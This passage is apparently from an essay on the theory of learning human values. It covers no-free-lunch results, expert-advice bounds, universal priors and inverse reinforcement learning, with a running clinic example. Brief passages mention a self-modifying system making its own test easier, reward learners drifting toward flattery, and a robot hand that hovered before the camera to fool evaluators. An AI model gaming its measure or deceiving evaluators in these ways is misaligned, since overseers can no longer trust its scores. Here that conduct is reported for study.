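Judging whether any of these changes is an improvement requires a measure of success. Live-SWE-Agent is judged by whether it resolves software issues, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine by the productivity measure that guides its search. If a system could freely edit its own measure, the easiest way to raise its score would be to make the test easier. Self-rewriting therefore lets more of the system change, sometimes much more, but some standard for judging the changes stays fixed. Coding has a reasonable standard because one can run a program and see whether it works.

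### Inherited assumptions and new tasks

The rule learned by an ideal learner with memory carries its meta-learner's assumptions in another form, because the learner's prior is the distribution of its training tasks. Real networks can depart from that prior. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers handled tasks that a prior limited to the training tasks would have ruled out.

A defender of the claim can reply that these networks inherited a different assumption, a preference for simple solutions, which helped because the new tasks came from the same simple distribution as the training tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that no learner beats another on average over all possible tasks, so a preference that helps on some tasks must hurt on others. I think this reply is correct, but it makes the claim much weaker. Designers can act on the original claim, that the rule carries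 the assumptions of its training data, because they choose the data. The weaker claim, that the rule carries some assumption, is true of every learner and doesn't help designers predict which new tasks the rule will handle.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats linear tasks as points on a sphere, trains transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, and tests them on tasks near the opposite pole. The transformers failed these tests when the training region was small and succeeded once it extended to about 120 degrees from the first pole. This threshold stayed roughly the same however many dimensions the tasks had. On an ordinary sphere, a region extending 120 degrees from a pole covers three quarters of the surface. So the transformers generalised to tasks unlike any they had seen, but only after training on most of the range, and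 the new tasks were still linear.

This offers some hope that an assistant could learn the values of the patient who cares most about staying independent. If no patient in the training data had that priority, an ideal Bayesian with the training prior could never discover it. A network trained on a wide enough variety of patients might still predict this patient's choices well. Its designers could not tell from the training data whether it would, so they would have to test it on kinds of patients they had deliberately left out. They would also have to repeat the test during training, because if Cagnetta and Christensen's result carries over, the network could lose this ability while its score on the training patients was still improving.

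## Guarantees that do not depend on a prior

A designer can train several networks, test each on patients it has never seen, and keep the one that predicts them best. This selects a learning method by its past performance and seems to require no opinion about what patients value. If past performance alone could determine the choice, the designer could stop worrying about the top-level assumptions.

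### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, argued that records can't settle it without a further assumption. The argument concerns a learner that sees the answers to some questions and has to guess the answers to others. Let f be the true function from a finite set of questions to a finite set of answers, m the number of answered questions in the training data, and C the learner's error on questions outside those data. As Wolpert (2021) states it in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, the theorem is that for every value c,

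Σ_f P(C = c | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. The sum counts each conceivable f once, so dividing it by the number of functions gives a uniform average over problems. The theorem requires that, whatever the guess, the same number of answers produce each size of loss. Scoring 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one meets this condition. The training answers must also depend on f only at the questions they answer.

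Suppose a treatment is either painful or painless, short or long, and given at home or in hospital. That makes eight kinds of treatment. If we describe a patient by which kinds they would accept, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patients. Ruth has refused six kinds. Four of the possible patients fit this record, because she might accept both remaining kinds, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever a method predicts about those two kinds, it is entirely right for one of the four patients, half right for two and entirely wrong for one. Its average error over the four is therefore 1/2, whether it predicts that Ruth will refuse both kinds or accept both.

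Under squared error, some guesses have a lower average loss than others. If the answer could be 0, 1 or 2, guessing 1 has an average loss of 2/3 and guessing 0 has 5/3. But this advantage comes from guessing cautiously, without learning anything. Wolpert notes that even under squared error, an algorithm does no better on average than a randomised version of itself.

Cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods, hides part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the smallest error on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the largest error. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that either procedure, with a fixed list of candidates, is itself a learning algorithm because it turns data into guesses. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore applies to both, and choosing the worst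 performer works as well as choosing the best when averaged over all problems. Wolpert gives the example of Professor Smith, whose methods have usually beaten Professor Jones's. Someone who expects Smith to keep winning does no better, on a uniform average over possible worlds, than someone who expects the lead to flip.

### What the uniform average assumes

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) object that a uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that distribution, the next answer remains fifty-fifty no matter how many answers the learner has seen.

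Wolpert replies that the uniform average over problems is a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't express a belief about the world. Anyone who thinks the true distribution isn't uniform still has to say which one it is. Wolpert also proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that averages over all priors instead of all problems. If one algorithm beats another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

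Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this second average is a uniform prior over priors, which collapses into the uniform prior that critics had already rejected. Schurz is right, and the collapse works the same way as the one that turned priors A and B into 0.62. However, not every uniform hyperprior prevents learning, so a designer who wants one still has to choose what it is uniform over. Wolpert's average, which does prevent learning, covers every distribution over complete worlds. With a hyperprior spread evenly over the share of patients who put comfort first, an assistant also starts at 1/2, but it then learns from each patient.

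Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that does not rely on the uniform average. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

They don't find this alarming, because many standard algorithms take a second input, a model that the user chooses. We can then ask how well the algorithm does relative to that model. For a simple form of cross-validation, which trains m methods on half of n records and tests them on the other half, they prove that

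expected error of the chosen method ≤ lowest expected error among the m methods + √(ln m ÷ n)

With 16 methods and 10,000 patient records, the last term is 0.017. By similar reasoning, anti-cross-validation ends up close to the worst of the sixteen. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because with this much data, under the uniform distribution, the best and worst of the sixteen would both have errors close to 1/2, so it would hardly matter which one the designer picked.

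Cross-validation is therefore a sensible way to choose a method, but its guarantee only compares the chosen method with the others on the list, which may all be bad. The guarantee also requires that new patients come independently from the same distribution as the records, so it no longer applies if the designer moves the assistant to a clinic with a different mix of patients.

### Prediction with expert advice

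Another kind of guarantee makes no assumption about where patients come from. In prediction with expert advice, N methods (the "experts") each make a prediction in every round, and the learner combines these into its own prediction. The outcome then appears, and the learner and every method incur a loss between 0 and 1. Outcomes may follow any pattern, even one that an opponent designs to defeat the learner.

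Copying whichever method has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts that the patient will accept and another always predicts refusal. An opponent can make the learner wrong every time by choosing the outcome that defeats the method it is copying, although one of the two methods is right at least half the time. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that the learner can avoid this by hedging. It gives method i the weight

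wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the method's total loss so far and η is a learning rate, and it predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions. (If it must pick a single option, it can follow a method at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the guarantee below then holds on average.)

The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best method in hindsight. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a standard bound which, for equal starting weights and a constant η, becomes

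regret after T rounds ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

provided the loss from an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the losses. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N. A round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The sum also can't fall below the weight of the best method. So if the learner's total loss is L and the best method's is L*,

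e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives the bound. It is smallest when η = √(8 ln N ÷ T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N).

For 16 methods and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047 and the regret is at most √(5,000 × 2.773), or about 118, which is about 0.012 per round.

| Methods | Rounds | Largest possible regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 100 | 11.8 | 0.118 |
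| 16 | 10,000 | 118 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 |

Adding methods loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. The bound is much less useful when there are few rounds. Over a patient's three decisions, the total loss is at most 3, so a bound of 2.0 rules out very little. The bound becomes useful only when the assistant adds up its losses over a whole clinic, and the assistant can do well on that total while still doing badly for Omar.

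The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose every outcome is a fair coin toss and all sixteen methods guess at random. Each method will average 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, and no learner can average fewer. The luckiest method will typically make about 4,910 errors, so the learner's regret will be about 90.

The starting weights are still a prior. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) writes the method with an explicit prior over the experts and treats the later weights as a posterior. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the outcome, and η is 1, the weights follow Bayes' rule exactly. But the prior's support need not contain the truth, because the bound compares the learner with the best method available and holds even if all of them are wrong. A method with a low starting weight merely takes longer to gain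 influence. However, if all sixteen methods ignore independence, the bound guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best of them.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these bounds to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't justify learning from experience by pointing to its past success, because that argument already relies on learning from experience. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz starts from the mathematical result that meta-induction, which weights methods of prediction by their past success, is optimal among the methods it has access to, whatever the world is like. He then observes that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction favours it. This gives a non-circular justification for ordinary induction.

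Wolpert accepts that such bounds are "free lunches". The no-free-lunch theorem compares the average performance of algorithms taken separately, whereas meta-induction uses how their errors vary together. Schurz adds that the learner must have access to a rival's predictions. Meta-induction is not guaranteed to match an anti-inductive rival whose predictions are hidden, but once it has access to them, its success will approach the rival's in any world where the rival does best.

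The argument still has gaps. Wolpert objects that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so guarantees for a learner that reweights its methods every round say little about science. Sterkenburg points out that the second step requires science to have outperformed its rivals by a wide margin. If science has a weight of 0.1 and thirty rivals have 0.03 each, science has the largest weight, but the rivals determine the prediction whenever they agree. Even with a wide margin, the argument justifies following science only for now, since meta-induction would stop following it if its record worsened.

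A further difficulty is that people keep inventing methods, and a bound for the original sixteen doesn't cover new ones. In a sequel, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods join the list.

### The universal prior

One way to avoid leaving out a method is to include every method that a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff proposed a version of this in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the idea for sequences of 0s and 1s. Number all the computable probability distributions over such sequences μ₁, μ₂ and so on, give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the mixture

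ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x)

Each term in this sum is nonnegative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x)

for every i and every sequence x. This is the dominance inequality. Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of μᵢ by more than −log w(i), however long the sequence. A common choice is w(i) = 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program for μᵢ, which limits the extra loss to k bits.

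But no computer can run the mixture. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never converges on it. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by widening the class of distributions to include some that a computer can only approximate, but Sterkenburg argues that a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats this too.

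The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, in effect the programming language, because program lengths differ from one machine to another. Any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. That constant doesn't grow with the data, but it can be large. If the program for "comfort first" is 20 bits shorter on one machine than the program for "long life first", comfort starts about a million times as probable. In the medical example, offsetting this would take about 72 choices.

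A learner that only predicts can eventually make up for a badly chosen universal Turing machine with enough data, but an agent that acts may never get those data. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers had conjectured that it would come to act optimally in any computable environment. Leike and Hutter refuted this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) by constructing universal priors under which AIXI does not.

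*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes several such priors. The "dogmatic" prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy that the prior's designer picks, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior gives most of its weight to environments where departing from the policy ends all future reward, so AIXI never departs from it and never discovers that doing so wouldn't end its reward. Similarly, an assistant that is almost sure patients will stop trusting it if it mentions care at home will never mention home care. It may correctly predict the results of all its other advice and still get no evidence of this mistake.

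According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration can alleviate the problem. One such method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. In a clinic, an assistant using this method would sometimes give a patient advice that it expects to be worse than the alternatives.

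### Logical induction

Uncertainty about mathematics needs a different sort of guarantee, because a reasoner may know all the axioms and still not know what follows from them. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines it over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Very roughly, the algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficient (polynomial-time) trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

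Suppose the market kept pricing an easily recognised series of provable statements at 50 cents each. A trader could buy each one and gain 50 cents when it was proved. This can't go on forever in a logical inductor, so its prices for that series must approach $1, often long before it could prove the individual statements. It also learns to give suitable probabilities to statements that look random, and to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

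The designer still has to supply the formal language, the axioms and a process that keeps producing proofs. The criterion allows traders any finite profit, so it sets no general limit on how bad the early prices can be. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, bets on it are never settled, and different logical inductors can end up giving it different probabilities. To use logical induction to learn what a patient values, the designer would need axioms that settle statements about values, and finding those axioms is most of the original problem.

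### When the answer never appears

Each of these guarantees measures the learner's performance against something it eventually sees, such as a hidden patient record, the outcome of a round, the next symbol or a proof. Exponential weights also require the learner to see the loss of every expert after each round, including those whose advice it ignored, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out. If it sees only the loss from the option it chose, bounds still exist, but the best possible regret grows like √(NT) instead of √(T ln N), because the learner has to use rounds to try each option.

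An assistant can see whether Omar accepts a treatment, but not whether accepting it served what he values. Expert advice therefore guarantees good predictions of his choices, but these may not show what he values. The two assistants described earlier, with opposite human models, came to make the same forecasts while drawing opposite conclusions about what the patient wanted. If a learner uses them as its experts from that point on, their losses are equal in every round, so their weights never change. If the weights start equal, the learner gives comfort a probability of 0.5, and care at home and further treatment both have an expected utility of 6. Any difference in the starting weights would therefore decide the recommendation, and more accurate forecasts couldn't correct it.

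According to the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), even a learner with unlimited data can at best identify the set of models that will always fit the data equally well, and can't choose among them. For a value learner, that set may include models with opposite values. A separate no-free-lunch result covers this problem.

A designer can replace the missing answer with a visible one, for instance by asking patients a year later how well the advice suited them. Suppose, generously, that patients could rate what each of sixteen methods had advised, and that the loss based on a rating never differs from the true loss by more than ε. Then

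true regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N) + 2εT

because the error can flatter the learner by ε in each round and count against the best method by the same amount. With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the bound is 118 + 2,000, or about 0.21 a round. More rounds shrink the first part towards zero per round but never reduce the second.

The errors cancel if the ratings are wrong by the same amount for every method, and do the most harm when they favour some methods over others. If patients give high ratings to advice that flatters them, the learner will move its weight towards the method that flatters them most, and its regret as measured by the ratings will be low. The designer can't determine ε from the ratings alone, and so has to assume a value for it or find other evidence about how ratings relate to what patients value.

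## Learning how to interpret evidence about human values

Unlike most prediction problems, value learning provides no correct answer to score a guess against. The assistant can watch Omar for years and still see only what he does and says.

The assistant can ask Omar, but his answer is one more piece of evidence to interpret, because people have only a best guess about their own values and revise it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* points out how often people say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and found it disappointing. There may also not be one number to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them.

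Whatever the evidence, the assistant needs a human model to interpret it. Can it learn that model too?

### One set of choices, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function, which says how good each action is for that person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. One is the reward function R. The other is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, the complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

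p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, but even then it can't recover the reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

Suppose Omar would accept a gruelling treatment, refuse a place in a hospice and accept a place in a drug trial. The table gives four explanations. Each number is how much better accepting is for him than refusing.

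| How Omar chooses | Treatment | Hospice | Trial | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever is better for him | +2 | −1 | +1 | Find more ways to prolong his life |
| Picks whatever is worse for him | −2 | +1 | −1 | Do the opposite of what he picks |
| Acts from habit, whatever the value | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing helps or harms him |
| Picks whatever is better, and values only doing what he does | +1 | −1 | +1 | Leave him as he is |

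All four predict the same choices. The second Omar is an anti-optimiser, which means that both his values and his planning are reversed. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the two reversals cancel in every situation he could face.

Random mistakes don't separate the first two Omars either. A standard human model, noisy (or Boltzmann) rationality, says that people choose action a with probability

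P(a) = e^(βR(a)) ÷ Σ_b e^(βR(b))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, Omar accepts a treatment worth 2 more than refusal 88% of the time. With β = −1 and a treatment worth 2 less, he also accepts it 88% of the time, because only the product of β and R matters.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as whether all of Omar's rewards are doubled, which doesn't change his best choices. An observer can resolve some others by watching a person in more environments, but that can't help here because the observer already knows what Omar would do in all of them. Guessing wrong can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with Omar's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

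### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this preference by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Solomonoff's universal prior does.

The anti-optimiser's program is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, because it is the same program with two minus signs added. If those took ten bits, a simplicity prior would favour the ordinary Omar by about a thousand to one. But this advantage depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise, the ordinary Omar's program might need the ten extra bits instead.

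The explanations in the last two rows of the table are a worse problem because they are probably simpler than the true one. Running a program for Omar's planner and reward function produces his policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The habit explanation needs only that program and a few more bits. A realistic explanation must also specify where Omar goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of those people's choices would need to include the size of this bias and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details take 100 bits that the policy doesn't already contain, the realistic explanation's prior probability is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Observing more choices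 can't close this gap, because both explanations predict every choice correctly.

The habit explanation can predict new choices without listing old ones. It can describe Omar's habits compactly, as "whatever someone who wanted a long life would do", and then add that Omar wants nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable language, though what counts as reasonable is a long-standing open question. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex. As evidence, they note that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple formula for it.

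### How people manage it

People infer one another's values all the time and often reach the same conclusions. According to *Normative assumptions*, they do this by adding assumptions that don't come from observation. One such assumption is that regret is evidence of what a person wanted. If Omar says "I shouldn't have agreed to that", most of us conclude that he made a mistake by his own standards.

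Without that assumption, his remark is just another action to explain, and an anti-optimiser might well express regret about things that went well for him. If the assistant instead assumes that people express regret after 80% of choices that went against their values and 10% of choices that served them, one expression of regret multiplies the odds that the choice was a mistake by eight. A LessWrong post on normative assumptions and regret explains that such an assumption can be treated as an extra update or as a change to the prior over pairs of planners and rewards. The two are equivalent, though one may be much easier to compute.

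### A hyperprior over human models

An assistant could put a hyperprior over human models and update it on the data. Suppose the original human model, M, has acceptance rates of 30% for comfort-first patients and 60% for the others, and M′ is the same model with the two rates swapped. The assistant gives M a probability of q, and gives the patient being comfort-first the usual probability of 0.62.

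It then watches one patient make thousands of choices and accept 60% of them. Two explanations remain. Either M is right and the patient wants a long life, which had a prior probability of 0.38q, or M′ is right and the patient wants comfort, which had a prior probability of 0.62(1 − q). Both predict 60%, so the patient's choices don't change the ratio of their probabilities.

| Probability of M at the start (q) | Probability of comfort after thousands of choices |
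|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

With q = 0.5, the assistant learns to predict the patient's behavior very well but learns nothing about what the patient values, so its belief about comfort is exactly what it was before it met the patient. With q = 0.99, it reaches a confident answer, but only because the designer was confident in M.

Adding a hyperprior over q doesn't help, because it averages out to a single q. A hyperprior over human models can break the tie only if it already favors one side.

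### Learning biases from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner anyway, using the weakest extra assumptions they could find. Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This lets evidence about someone's biases carry over from one task to another, but the anti-optimiser also plans in the same way every time, so they needed a second assumption. They tried two versions:

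- The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It studies the planner there, then uses what it has learned to infer rewards in the other tasks.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

In the clinic, the first version might mean having patients play a game for money. The designer would know that they want to win, and could use their mistakes in the game to interpret their medical decisions.

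Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The people sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One was optimal and five had biases: two gave too much weight to immediate rewards in different ways, one planned only a few steps ahead, one underestimated the chance of slipping, and one overestimated it. Another six were noisy versions of these. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated person. In the version with known rewards, it knew the reward for 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000.

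The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each inferred reward function and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward it earned.

| What the learner assumed | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Rewards known for some tasks, planner learned | 89.5% |
| People are near-optimal, planner adjusted | 86.4% |
| No starting point, planner and rewards learned together | 2.6% |

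Learning the bias beat both standard assumptions. The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner in that row had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour in new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, against 63.6% for the learner that started from a near-optimal planner. A designer who chose between these two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one in the last row.

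Shah and colleagues were still disappointed. All the learners in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the reward earned from the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did best with all six noise-free demonstrators, even the biased ones, but it earned only 8.7% with the plain noisy demonstrator and averaged 71.9% over all twelve. Better planning networks would reduce the approximation loss, but the learner would still need the second assumption.

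The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues admit. Someone may be overconfident at a game and far too cautious about surgery. They suggest using meta-learning to learn a prior over planners, which would let the learner discover how much biases vary between tasks. In earlier work on meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning, Kelvin Xu and colleagues (2018) used many tasks to learn a prior over what people want, but they weren't trying to find systematic biases. In either case, if the outer loop scores the learner by how well it predicts behaviour, the reversed explanation scores just as well.

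A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a grid with a dangerous hole between a person and two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An assistant that knows Omar is an optimist might therefore learn more from his choices than from those of a more careful patient, but it would misread his choices if it assumed he was careful.

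### Learning from a whole community

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a hierarchical model of how children might learn moral values from watching others. Each person in the model cares about other people's welfare to different degrees, and six principles determine how much: concern for oneself, for family, for one's own group, for everybody, for people who have returned favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The weight that person i places on person j is

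αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢₚ · fₚ(i, j)

where wᵢₚ is how much i cares about principle p, fₚ(i, j) is 1 if the principle applies to the two of them and 0 otherwise, and φᵢⱼ covers personal feelings that no principle explains.

The principles make learning much easier. In a community of 20 people, a learner that treated every pair separately would have to find 380 weights. With six principles, it has to find 120, six for each person. The model also assumes that each person's weights vary around their group's average, and the learner infers the group averages and individual weights together. If it learns that Ruth cares a lot about family, it can predict how she will treat a cousin who was not in its data.

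Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner that mostly observed decisions made by its own family and group. It soon estimated their values well but remained very uncertain about the values of people in the other group, even as the number of observations rose from 500 to 2,000. It quickly identified the members of the cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at identifying which individuals exchanged favours.

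The model lets a learner discover that groups have different norms, which improves on assuming a single human nature. It takes the six principles, noisy rationality and the form of the priors as given. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their choice of priors is provisional, but they don't treat the choice rule as something the child has to learn. If the choice rule had the wrong sign, the learner would conclude that people in a community care most about those they actually care least about.

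Personalised reward models apply the same structure to people who use language models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60% of users like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, a single reward model learns a mild preference for bluntness and applies it to everyone. A personalised one can give each user u a score of the form

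r_u(x) = w_u1 · r₁(x) + w_u2 · r₂(x) + …

where x is an answer, the functions r₁, r₂ and so on are common to all users, and the weights differ from user to user. Everyone's data help to train the common functions and a prior over the weights, so the model can learn a new user's weights from few choices. Suppose users who like gentle answers pick them 80% of the time and users who like blunt ones pick them 20% of the time. After a new user picks one gentle answer, the probability that they like bluntness falls from 0.6 to 0.27.

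As in the clinic, partial pooling also spreads mistakes. If nearly everybody falls for flattering answers, a shared function will reward flattery, and the prior will imply that new users value it.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

No designer will get the human model exactly right, so it matters how much damage small errors do. Hong and colleagues found that, in theory, even very small errors can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, there is a true model as close as we like to the assumed one for which the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

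In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter describes what they value. The true model matches the assumed one, except that people with an extremely low parameter are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the learner observed. If the interval is small enough, the two models hardly differ, but the one observed choice now suggests that the person's parameter is extremely low. Real people are unlikely to have such a bias around exactly the choices a learner observes.

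Hong and colleagues then ruled out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action is a well-behaved (strongly log-concave) function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c measures how sharply behaviour depends on rewards, and the error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Because the left side is squared, halving the bound on the distance between the inferred and the true rewards requires a human model with a quarter of the error.

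They tested this on grids and on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing video game. In one experiment, they trained a model to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the learner's human model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the theorem assumes that exactly one set of rewards fits the data best under the true human model. Under that assumption, it shows that a roughly correct human model gives roughly correct values, but it does not show how anyone could know that the model is roughly correct and not reversed.

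In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the human model are harmless when a learner has unlimited data. No error is harmless if the learner assumes that people are perfectly optimal. A learner that instead assumes people are noisily rational will still find the best course of action as long as people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation, and choose every action at least occasionally. If the learner must also rank all the other courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy people are.

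The standard models all lead to wrong conclusions about people's values if they are wrong about how much people discount the future. Suppose Omar refuses a treatment that would reduce his comfort by 5 units now and bring a benefit worth 10 next year. He gives next year only 40% of the weight of today, so the benefit is worth 4 to him now. An assistant that assumes a weight of 90% will conclude that the benefit will be worth less than 5.6 to him next year, rather than 10. The models also lead to wrong conclusions if they are wrong about what people's actions lead to.

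Skalse and Abate counted a learner as successful only if the best behaviour under its inferred rewards was exactly right, but they expect a small error in the discount rate to produce a small error in behaviour. Hong and colleagues' results support this expectation where their assumptions hold, although their bound can be far too loose to guarantee anything useful. For example, with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it allows a divergence of 20.

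An AI's model of a person can also be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, a patient whose doctor never mentioned care at home will seem to have rejected it if the AI assumes they knew about it. In the paper's simulations, such errors usually made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases it inferred the opposite of the truth.

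People may also be wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators watching the video gave it good marks because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs can attribute the good marks to grasping instead of hovering.

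In Lang and Forré's theory, an evaluator scores something by adding up the values of the features they believe it has, each multiplied by how strongly they believe it is present. Suppose Ruth scores a care plan 8 because she thinks it will avoid pain and keep her at home. This shows only that the two features are worth 8 together. If she scores another plan 3 because she thinks it will avoid pain but keep her in hospital, then avoiding pain is worth 3 and being at home is worth 5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. But the learner has to know those beliefs, and Ruth won't list hers. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to represent a range of beliefs that includes the real ones, but they haven't yet tested this.

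### Taking the prior from people

People already share assumptions that break the tie, so a designer might get the prior from them. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a way to do this for questions in general. When a neural network trained on past data is used in new circumstances, it relies on a prior that nobody chose and that depends on details of its training. Christiano wants it to rely on the prior a thoughtful person would use, even when there is too much data for anyone to read.

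Let D be past cases with known answers and D* new cases without them. The method searches for a text Z, a set of background assumptions and lessons, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

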